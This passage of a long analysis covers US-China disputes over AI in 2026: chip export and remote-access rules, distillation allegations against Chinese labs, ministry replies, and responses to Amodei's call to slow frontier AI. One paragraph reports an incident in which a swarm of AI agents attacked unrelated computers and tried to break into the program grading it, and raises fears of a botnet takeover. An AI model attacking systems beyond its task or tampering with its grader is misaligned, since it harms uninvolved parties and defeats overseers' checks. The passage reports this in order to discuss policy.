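| Nvidia's most powerful chips, Blackwell and Rubin | No sales |
| Nvidia's older H200 | Case-by-case licences for vetted buyers, with a volume cap and a 25% tariff |
| Computing time in a data centre abroad | The chip supplier needs a licence if the centre gives such customers more than a set amount of computing power |

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the threshold for computing time equals the maximum power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The threshold applies to customers based in China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, though retailers' and social media companies' recommendation systems are exempt. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting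 requirements. The rule can also cover chips already abroad. If a data centre starts renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner must get American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

American permission to sell chips to China has not led to steady trade. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for the Chinese government to let them into the mainland. Beijing limits these imports because it wants companies to use domestic processors. The Chinese government therefore objects to American limits on chips while limiting its own companies' access to one of them. These positions are consistent if it objects to Washington making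 the decision, but they weaken any suggestion that China simply wants to be allowed to buy.

Both ministries responded to the November rule on the 17th. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo called the rule typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction. The commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

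"Long-arm jurisdiction" is a fair description, because a Malaysian data centre serving a Chinese customer in Malaysia may now need a licence from Washington, even if its owner took no part in the original sale of the chips. The charge of abusing export controls also has some support. BIS says that renting out chips in this way has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review expects that position to surprise many of the companies involved, and Morrison Foerster calls it contestable.

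It is harder to settle whether the rule overstretches national security. A model trained on rented chips is just as capable as one trained on purchased chips, so anyone who accepts the ban on sales has good reason to accept a limit on rental. The amount of computing power being rented is also large. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from data centres rented abroad by the end of 2027. The real disagreement is about the original ban on sales, and neither ministry argued that point in its reply. On 23 November a reporter asked Guo whether China was in talks to buy the less advanced chips that Trump was willing to sell. Guo answered only that China had already made its position on export controls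 clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

### The charge of industrial-scale distillation

The dispute over models began with complaints from companies. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders had used their models' answers to train rival systems. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between its model Claude and Chinese laboratories. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, accused mostly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

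Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Kratsios said that the US government had information that the company had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The Indian Express' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reports that Moonshot responded by attributing K3's gains to original changes to its architecture. That may be true, but it would not rule out distillation, because a company can design a new architecture and still train it partly on another model's answers.

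On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory about six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They listed the American models each company had allegedly targeted and the skills it was after. Alibaba, for example, allegedly wanted to make its Qwen models better at customer service, and Z.AI allegedly wanted step-by-step reasoning. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the advisory as the US government's most detailed public account so far.

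This is still one side's account. The records of who queried the models belong to American companies that compete with the accused, and outsiders can't easily check them. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that this was an inference and that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

The agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to its models V3 and R1, but most of the American models on SecureWorld's list of targets, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, appeared after DeepSeek had first released both. For those targets, the allegation can only concern later versions of V3 and R1. The agencies also claimed that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. That figure dates from the original V3 of December 2024, so the claim must depend on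 distillation from older American models, such as variants of GPT-4. The dates don't clear DeepSeek, but they make the agencies' claim about the training cost weaker than the rest of their case.

### The commerce ministry's answer of 9 September

The commerce ministry responded late the following evening. Its spokesperson began by calling the charge 于事无凭，于法无据, roughly "without evidence in fact, without basis in law". National Law Review (2026) published a full English translation.

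The spokesperson's factual denial did not address any of the six companies, any American model or any of the agencies' figures. In July MOFCOM had at least argued that Chinese models came out too soon after the American ones to be explained by copying. That argument has some force for K3, a very large model released within weeks of the period when Fable 5 was in use. But developers can add distilled answers late in training, when they are refining an existing model, and the agencies alleged that Moonshot sought data for those stages.

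In Xinhua's Chinese text, the ministry rejects the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation but seems to take for granted that Chinese companies distil. The spokesperson complained that American officials had threatened sanctions over "Chinese companies' distillation activities" (中国企业蒸馏行为). This phrase lacks the dismissive "so-called" used earlier for the accusation itself.

Whether the legal denial holds up depends on which law it refers to. American officials have ample power to punish foreign companies. Just Security, a legal publication, lists the Entity List and emergency sanctions among the tools they could use, but the existence of these powers doesn't show that distillation is theft. American copyright law gives little protection to machine-written text, so the clearest wrong is breach of contract. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing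 models, and neither offers its service in China. In their advisory, the agencies likewise say that the Chinese companies violated the American firms' terms of use, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). A breach of contract normally gives the injured company grounds to sue. Whether it also justifies government sanctions is debatable, and the ministry would have had a better argument if it had raised only that question.

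The spokesperson then called distillation a "neutral technical method" and a common way for models to "learn from each other". Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the American agencies agree the technique is legitimate. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The agencies objected to the scale and lack of permission, and the ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address either. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, had noted the same combination in July, when the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everyone distils. Both claims could be true, but the fact that distillation is common is not evidence that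 Chinese companies didn't distil American models.

#### Double standards

The spokesperson then alleged double standards, saying that American companies' own research reports disclosed that they "extensively" distil Chinese models. The ministry had made a similar claim in July, but hedged it with "it is understood that". In September it cited the reports, though it didn't name a company or a report on either occasion. Xinhua's English version, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), more cautiously attributes the practice to "some U.S. enterprises".

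Much of the public evidence concerns companies using models, not distilling them. Uber and Airbnb, for example, have acknowledged using Chinese open models, according to Singh in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*. The state newspaper China Daily blurred this distinction further in *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), which argued that Washington was in effect letting American companies distil Chinese open-weight models, since a new voluntary American framework exempted those models from government safety tests.

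Still, the ministry's claim is true of at least one large company. In 2025 Nvidia released a family of reasoning models, OpenReasoning-Nemotron, which it openly described as distilled from DeepSeek's R1. But DeepSeek had published R1 under a licence that allows distillation, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid distillation of their models. The example therefore counters the view that distillation is in itself an attack, but the agencies did not argue that.

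The ministry could have made a stronger charge of double standards. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that the American companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and news organisations who say that they trained models on copyrighted work without permission. A company that defends learning from other people's books as fair, but calls learning from its model's answers theft, needs to explain the difference. The ministry left this argument out, perhaps because Chinese companies have also trained on other people's work.

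#### Monopoly and hegemony

The spokesperson then tried to present a security matter as a competition matter. Using an old formula in Chinese polemic, the spokesperson said that the United States acts "in the name of" (为名) fighting distillation but practises monopoly "in reality" (之实). The ministry's evidence was that security agencies had issued the advisory, which tied the profits of "individual companies" to national security. The ministry also attacked the companies' user agreements for "broad geographical restrictions" and other 霸王条款, an everyday Chinese term for unfair small print. It literally means "overlord clauses" and contains the same 霸 as the word for hegemony, a connection missing from the English translation "unfair terms".

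This is partly right, because much of the harm the agencies described is commercial. A Chinese company that copies skills from an American model avoids the cost of developing them. Bessent also described the matter as a race. On the day the advisory appeared, he told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

The charge of monopoly is close to the truth for advanced chips, since most Chinese models still run on Nvidia's products, but it is weak for models. Singh reports that Chinese models have accounted for at least 30% of business use on OpenRouter every week since February. The spokesperson's remedy is to treat AI as a set of "global" resources that everyone should be able to obtain openly and fairly. That principle would also apply to Alibaba, which has kept some of its own strongest models closed.

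#### Developing countries, dialogue and a threat

The ministry twice presented itself as speaking for others, when its spokesperson said that distillation helps close development gaps and that American policy keeps other countries from sharing in AI. A company in Kenya, for example, does benefit when it downloads a cheap Chinese model, but the benefit comes from the model's open release, and Moonshot could release an open model without distilling Claude. Guo's similar argument in January 2025 was stronger, because the rule at issue then directly limited what third countries could buy.

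After three paragraphs that each call American conduct "typical" of some offence, the spokesperson recalled that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and offered "constructive and professional" talks as equals. Trump and Xi were expected to meet later that month. The spokesperson also warned that China would take countermeasures if the United States used distillation as an excuse to act against Chinese AI companies. The Chinese term for "act against" is 遏压, a compound of the words for "contain" and "suppress". Both English versions translate it only as "suppress", which leaves out the accusation of containment. The spokesperson ended by hoping that Washington would work with China to manage risks through dialogue.

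### Two ministries, two tones

Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had responded much more mildly a few hours earlier. She said that China's AI came from "high-level self-reliance" and from openness, asked Washington to stop making groundless accusations, and called for cooperation. She does not mention hegemony, monopoly or countermeasures in Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026). The threat of countermeasures came from the commerce ministry, which would carry out any that involved trade.

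Mao's claim of self-reliance is at best half true. Chinese companies have produced original work that American companies study and reuse, but they depend heavily on American chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that developers had trained them on Nvidia's barred Blackwell chips.

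The foreign ministry had used sharper language in April, though it was no more specific. Guo demanded an end to "technological coercion" in reply to Kratsios's memo, whose claims he called "utterly groundless", according to the state broadcaster CGTN. Kratsios had accused Chinese actors of copying, but an accusation is not coercion unless it comes with a penalty. The word fit much better with the sanctions that Bessent threatened three months later, but by then the commerce ministry was using the term "AI hegemonism" instead.

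### When Anthropic withdrew its strongest models

*Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, a signed commentary in China Daily (Wang and Zhang, 2026), reports that in June 2026 the US government, citing national security, told Anthropic to cut foreigners off from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the commentary, Anthropic had no practical way to check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. The shutdown was temporary, since by September CyberScoop was describing Fable 5 as Anthropic's most advanced model on sale.

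Wang and Zhang compared the demand to Cold War tactics and called it "both naive and futile" to restrict AI with outdated export controls. Their best point is that export controls are poorly suited to online models. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips at a border, but an online model has users of every nationality, and an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. "Futile" is less convincing, because the order did remove the models from foreign users, though the drawbacks were severe.

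The episode also helped Chinese writers more than it hurt Chinese users, because Anthropic did not offer its models in China. The foreigners who lost access they were entitled to lived elsewhere, many in countries friendly to the United States. The shutdown gave them a practical reason to use open-weight models, most of which are now Chinese, because no government can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. The commentary is only a signed article, but the commerce ministry later raised the same grievance when it complained about "broad geographical restrictions" in user agreements.

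### Threats and countermeasures

Chinese ministries end most of these replies with a promise to take "necessary" or "firm" measures. They use this wording so often that it is little help in predicting what they will do. The September threat was a more useful test of whether they would act because it was conditional, and Washington soon came close to meeting the condition.

On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, saying the products could pass sensitive data to China. The same day the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) describes both measures. Neither was about distillation, so strictly speaking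 the condition was not met.

The commerce ministry still protested against both. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) describes the first order as a ban on AI from "Chinese companies", which makes it sound wider than a ban on DeepSeek. The ministry called that order discriminatory and a typical case of overstretching national security. But a government has a stronger claim to choose its own software than to control what others buy. Four months earlier, China had itself taken measures against 46 American companies in government procurement.

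Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports that the ministry later said the sanctions had no factual basis. That claim is wrong about Ding. A judge dismissed the economic espionage charges, which concern theft for a foreign government's benefit, but still sentenced Ding to a year in prison, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The claim may be right about others on the list. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that the State Department sanctioned for funding Ding's company, denies having invested in it. The ministry again promised "necessary measures" without specifying them.

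China has taken countermeasures in other technology disputes:

| When | What China did | What it was answering |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Banned exports to the US of critical minerals including gallium, germanium and antimony | Wider American chip controls |
| 2025 | Put the chip analysis company TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List | Help to foreign governments in "suppressing Chinese enterprises", among other charges |
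| June 2026 | Restricted exports to 10 American entities and took procurement measures against 46 companies | New names on an American list of "Chinese military companies" |
| August 2026 | Announced a package against American telecoms and security measures | Restrictions by the Federal Communications Commission and Homeland Security |

The Straits Times describes the minerals ban as retaliation for chip controls. The three later entries rest on the commerce ministry's own explanations, in which the ministry (MOFCOM) set out the case against TechInsights, defended the June measures (MOFCOM, 2026) and gave reasons for the August package. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) also presented that package as a response to American restrictions. Officials do not always admit to retaliating. When Washington objected to the rare-earth controls of October 2025, the commerce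 ministry described them as a normal improvement to China's export control system.

China has acted on some of its threats, but they have been a poor guide to when it will act. It retaliated over chips in 2024 and over blacklists and telecoms rules in 2026. By late November, it had announced no countermeasures to follow its threats over distillation, the DeepSeek order and remote computing.

Beijing chose not to use its mineral exports to retaliate against the remote-access rule. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and a truce with Trump in November 2025 had suspended the export ban for a year. Beijing could have let the suspension lapse without announcing anything new, but on 24 November, eight days after BIS released the rule, it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items*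 (2026).

Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that China was "having some patience" while Washington decided, and that its response would depend on the damage to Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but could still escalate if Washington's next move went further. Both speak as experts, not for the government, but the extension fits what they say. China's restraint may not last. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that on 30 November China imposed worldwide export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts, citing national security. China did not present the controls as a response to the chip rule.

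## The Chinese response to the September 2026 call to slow down

Two well-known calls to limit the pace of AI development preceded Dario Amodei's essay. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. In October 2025 the institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Neither text singled out China or asked for export controls. If Chinese officials replied to either, their replies drew little notice abroad, so there is little to compare with the foreign ministry's answer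 to Amodei.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023. Models then could not seriously deceive people or attack computers, so researchers would have learned little from studying them in the time gained. By September 2026 he thought a slowdown had become necessary, but he added demands about China that the earlier calls had not included.

### What Amodei asked for

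Amodei published the essay on his website on Saturday 12 September and gave two reasons for his change of mind. He writes that AI companies have been using AI to build the next generation of AI since about the summer, and that progress has sped up drastically. The second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to break into the program that graded its performance. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

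Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once, whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of coordination with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei says pacing does not in itself mean halting progress. He hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research.

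In the essay, Amodei both calls for cooperation with China and warns about it. AP's report in the Los Angeles Times quotes him as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he predicts that if projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party took the lead, they would run the safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they escaped those risks, he writes, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. According to a Hong Kong report on the reply from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Amodei also did not want China to speed up while the United States slowed down.

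He therefore wanted Washington to keep China behind. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, lists his demands on computing power: no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds stronger protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. The essay thus contains all three kinds of limit, and they would bind different people:

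| Proposal | Kind of limit | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed limits on the rate of progress in democracies | Pace | American and allied companies |
| A "speed limit" on AI self-improvement, or a full pause | Pace | The United States and China |
| A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons | Use | The United States and China |
| No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and action on smuggling and remote computing | Access | China |
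| Action against distillation and the theft of models | Access | Chinese companies and other outsiders |

The table omits the outside evaluators because they would check that companies kept to the limits they had accepted, rather than limit anything themselves.

The demands about chips follow from Amodei's view, as Bauschard reports it, that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead the Chinese projects. Graylin put that lead at two or three months. If Graylin is right, the United States can't take the year or two that Amodei wants unless it lengthens its lead or China slows down too. Amodei proposes to attempt both, but tighter chip controls give China less reason to trust an American offer of joint restraint. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Chinese leaders think they were running out of time to act, and tempt them to act while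 they still could.

The New Indian Express article raises a similar objection using a mathematical model of a two-player race, from researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on these values, both players may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. According to the article, Amodei assumes that China would sprint, and he relies on export controls to stop it. But in the model, the laggard stops sprinting because its fear of a catastrophe grows, rather than because it has fewer chips. Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.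 A model this simple can't predict what China would do, but it suggests that Chinese leaders' own view of the danger matters more than his emphasis implies.

An agreed limit on speed would also be hard to verify. Amodei cites SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles, as a precedent. The article's writer replies that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

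### Who endorsed the essay

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither statement endorses the whole plan. Neither mentioned chips or China. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected the idea on Sunday, before anyone had asked the Chinese government about a slowdown.

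In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily to follow them.

### Guo's answer of 14 September

Reuters asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the call at a briefing on 14 September 2026. NetEase's *2026年9月14日外交部发言人郭嘉昆主持例行记者会* (2026) reprints the full exchange from the ministry's Chinese transcript. The reporter said that Amodei, Altman, Musk and others had called on AI companies to slow the development of frontier technology, and that, according to Amodei, China's "keeping its lead" (保持领先) in AI would endanger American national security. The reporter then asked for the ministry's view. The Chinese wording implies that China already leads, whereas Amodei had warned that it might gain a lead.

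The transcript confirms that Reuters asked about a slowdown, which Zhu and Wang had left out. News reports differed on whether the ministry referred to "vicious" or "malicious" competition, and the ministry's own text uses "vicious".

Guo's answer consists of two sentences:

| Chinese | Literal translation |
|---|---|
| 人工智能的发展关乎全人类共同福祉， | The development of AI concerns the common well-being of all humanity, |
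| 各方应共同推动人工智能开放、包容、普惠、向善。 | and all parties should together promote AI that is open, inclusive, beneficial to everyone and directed towards good. |
| 散播各种威胁叙事， | Spreading all kinds of threat narratives |
| 搞对抗和恶性竞争， | and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition |
| 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程， | will only disrupt the process of global AI governance |
| 不符合任何一方利益。 | and is in no party's interest. |

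The statement about well-being could be the start of an argument against slowing down, since delaying AI would also delay its benefits, but Guo didn't make that argument. Amodei could agree with the statement, since his essay begins with the diseases that AI might cure.

None of the four qualities Guo wanted for AI is about speed. "Open" comes closest to disagreeing with Amodei, but that disagreement would be about access. Earlier in the briefing, according to the English transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Guo discussed Xi's visit to the BRICS summit of emerging economies in New Delhi, where Xi proposed an "open source and inclusive AI initiative". Openness in that sense means that other countries can get the technology. A chip ban or a closed model conflicts with it, but an agreed pause doesn't have to.

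"Confrontation and vicious competition" describes export controls much better than a slowdown, in which companies would compete less. It also fits Trump's remark the day before that "whoever wins AI, wins", though nothing in the answer shows that Guo had Trump in mind.

Guo complained of harm to "global AI governance", not to Chinese companies or technical progress. A government that opposed every limit on AI would have little reason to object to a disruption of rule-making. But governance can mean many things besides limiting the pace of AI development, so his complaint doesn't show that he supports such a limit. His closing words, "in no party's interest", include the United States and leave room for talks. Xi and Trump were due to meet ten days later.

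In his response, Guo did not name any country, company or person. He did not use the word "slow" and neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. He also did not mention chips or distillation, the parts of the essay that affected China most directly. When asked about Panama and Taiwan in the same briefing, he did name the United States, urging "the US side" (美方) to stop sending wrong signals to supporters of Taiwanese independence.

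Guo may have left the United States out of the AI answer to keep the atmosphere calm before the summit, or he may simply have used a stock answer. China Daily (2026) reported that in June Mao Ning had described China's approach to AI as "open, inclusive and beneficial" and had said that AI should not slide into competition and confrontation. Guo added "threat narratives" and "vicious", but most of his wording was not new, so his answer is weak evidence of what the government thought about the new proposal.

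### A second answer the next day

After the briefing on 15 September, Bloomberg asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs to "clarify and elaborate on" its reply about slowing AI down. It also asked how China assessed the risks of AI, including its possible use to produce biological weapons. The ministry published the question and Guo's answer with that day's transcript.

Guo said that China had "noted" remarks by "some in the U.S. AI industry". In diplomatic language, "noted" (注意到) expresses neither approval nor disapproval. He said that the faster AI develops, the more important it is to steer it towards good, judge precisely how to regulate it, and promptly strengthen the safeguards that keep it from getting out of control. In Chinese, he described the speed with an old idiom, 一日千里 ("a thousand *li* in a day"), which usually expresses admiration.

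Guo and Amodei both worry that safeguards may fall behind the technology. Amodei would slow the technology until the safeguards catch up. Guo spoke only of strengthening the safeguards and took the technology's pace as given. This is the closest the ministry came to disagreeing with a slowdown, but Guo did not say that slowing down would be wrong or impossible.

In his second answer, Guo spoke of AI getting out of control and said that China took AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. This also supports the narrower reading of "threat narratives" as claims that China is dangerous. Guo gave no specific assessment of biological weapons, but he promised in general terms to prevent "abuse and misuse" and pointed to AI safety guidance that Chinese authorities had released on the 14th.

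In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Chinese-language text, as Xinhua carried it, Guo ended by saying that "individual countries or companies" (个别国家或企业) could hardly produce an effective solution by themselves. He wanted all countries to take part, with the United Nations as the main channel. Chinese officials often say "individual countries" when they mean the United States. By this standard, neither Anthropic's own commitments nor an agreement among democracies would be enough. Amodei would agree, since he also thinks that worldwide pacing needs China, but he would have the democracies keep their lead while they negotiate, whereas Guo wanted all countries to help write the rules.

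Guo's silence about a slowdown is more significant in this answer than in the first. Reuters had asked about two subjects, so he could choose which to address, but Bloomberg asked specifically for clarification on slowing down, and the ministry still took no position. Perhaps the leadership had not settled on one, or officials did not want to reveal it before the summit. The government would probably have said so if it were eager for a slowdown, and it could have refused as plainly as Trump did if it were determined to resist one.

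### The Global Times editorial

Global Times had already attacked the essay in an editorial on Sunday. La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* gives the editorial's title in Spanish, which translates as "Against China's AI: the US 'tech right' deploys the Cold War playbook". The label "tech right" is odd because it usually refers to technology figures who support Trump, and Trump rejected the proposal the same day.

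The newspaper conceded that the essay looked like a "rational statement" about global safety, but alleged that it had a "hidden agenda" against China. It said Amodei wanted to "strangle" Chinese AI, widen the gap and only then negotiate with Beijing about slowing down. As evidence, the editorial cited the ban on selling chips and chipmaking machines, action against distillation, and tighter security at AI companies to prevent the theft of their models' trained parameters.

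Amodei argued openly for all three in the essay, so they can't be evidence of anything hidden. The complaint about security is also weak, because a company that protects its files from thieves doesn't deprive China of anything it has a right to. The allegation about sequence is fairer, because Amodei wants to preserve the American lead while the two sides negotiate, and coordination with China is the last of his three steps, though he allows for a different order.

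The editorial went further about Amodei's motives. *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, quotes it as saying that his true aim was to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", preserve American hegemony in advanced technology and exclude China from global AI governance. The charge of exclusion contradicts the essay, in which Amodei proposes an agreement with China and says that worldwide pacing can't work without one. A wish to curb China also doesn't explain why he would slow down American companies, including his own. He does want to curb China's access to chips, but as a condition of the slowdown, whereas the editorial presents it as the whole purpose.

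The newspaper's editorial also warned that excluding China would raise the costs of trial and error and the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". This argument supports Amodei's case more than it weakens it, because it relies on the same danger that he bases his proposal on. It gives a reason to include China in safety work but doesn't justify keeping up the pace of AI development.

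On Monday Global Times followed the editorial with a report that quoted three Chinese researchers. Stan relates what they said:

- Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal inappropriate, groundless and hostile. Xiang objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while promoting restrictions to slow China down.
- Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that Chinese open-source models are rivals to Anthropic's own products.
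- Liu Shaoshan, who heads work on embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

Xiang identified a real tension, which critics outside China also noticed. The New Indian Express article likewise criticizes Amodei for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Xiao is right, and Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want action on distillation, but that doesn't show that the safety argument is wrong. Liu's remark about the political effects of how AI companies talk applies equally to Chinese leaders who call AI strategic. In the remarks Stan relates, none of the three said that slowing AI down would be a mistake if everyone did it.

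The researchers and the editorial writers named Amodei and attacked his motives. Guo spoke a day after the editorial appeared and did neither, and he did not use its terms "Cold War", "containment" or "hegemony" in either of his answers. The newspaper was evidently free to say these things, but the ministry chose not to repeat them.

### How reports enlarged the reply

Some of the overly broad readings of Guo's remark began with Chinese state media. Guo had spoken of "all kinds of threat narratives" (各种威胁叙事). In its Chinese report on the Foreign Ministry's answer, Xinhua changed this in the headline to "artificial intelligence threat narratives" (人工智能威胁叙事). A reader who saw only the headline could easily think that Guo had dismissed warnings about AI in general, and so the case for slowing down. Global Times published a heated editorial, but its English news report was more careful, keeping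 "threat narratives" and both parts of the reporter's question.

Foreign headlines went further than Guo's text. *China se alinha aos EUA e vê alarmismo em previsões sobre IA* ("China aligns itself with the US and sees alarmism in predictions about AI") appeared in Brazil's Jornal do Comércio (2026). Trump had refused a slowdown the day before, so the headline implied that Beijing had refused one too. Guo's text supports "alarmism", at least if "threat narratives" is read broadly, but it doesn't support the claim of alignment. The caption under Guo's photograph also reported him as saying that AI development is "a force for good". In the Chinese transcript, he says that all parties should steer AI towards good, which leaves open whether they will succeed.

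AP's report in the Los Angeles Times made a smaller, different error. It described Guo as hitting back at Amodei's call for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. That is a plausible reading of "confrontation and vicious competition", and the report correctly avoided saying that Guo rejected a slowdown. But Guo never mentioned the curbs, so the report presented an inference as the plain meaning of the reply.

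Stan's article mixes up the speakers. The headline says "Beijing" called the plan a Cold War script, but the phrase came from Global Times. The article reports that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI, and cites Monday's Global Times report as the source. A line under the headline criticises the ministry for treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy.

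The ministry was probably responding to the American security agencies' advisory on distillation, not to the blog post. On 9 September, three days before Amodei published, it had answered the advisory and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI. The remark that Stan quotes matches that statement in subject and tone. AP, reporting on the same Monday, mentioned the ministry's words only in connection with the advisory, and the Reuters report on the editorial mentions no commerce ministry response to Amodei. Most likely, Global Times cited the earlier statement as background and Stan took it for a reply to the blog post. If so, the criticism does not apply, because the ministry was answering an official publication by three American government agencies.

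The largest error was attributing a newspaper's words to Xi Jinping. Alberto wrote that Xi himself had called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and in the next sentence quoted the editorial from which the phrase came. The newspaper hardly commits the Chinese government, whereas every official must follow Xi. Alberto then contrasted a fearful industry with two "fearless governments" and concluded that the slowdown wasn't going to happen. The US president had publicly refused to slow down, but Alberto's claim about the Chinese government relied on an editorial.

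## The case against slowing down, premise by premise

Chinese advisers, company heads and state newspapers have given reasons for AI companies to keep up their pace, usually one or two each. No Chinese official has done so in public. Together, the reasons make a fairly complete argument, and a panel of senior advisers gave much of it in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026.

### The Hong Kong forum

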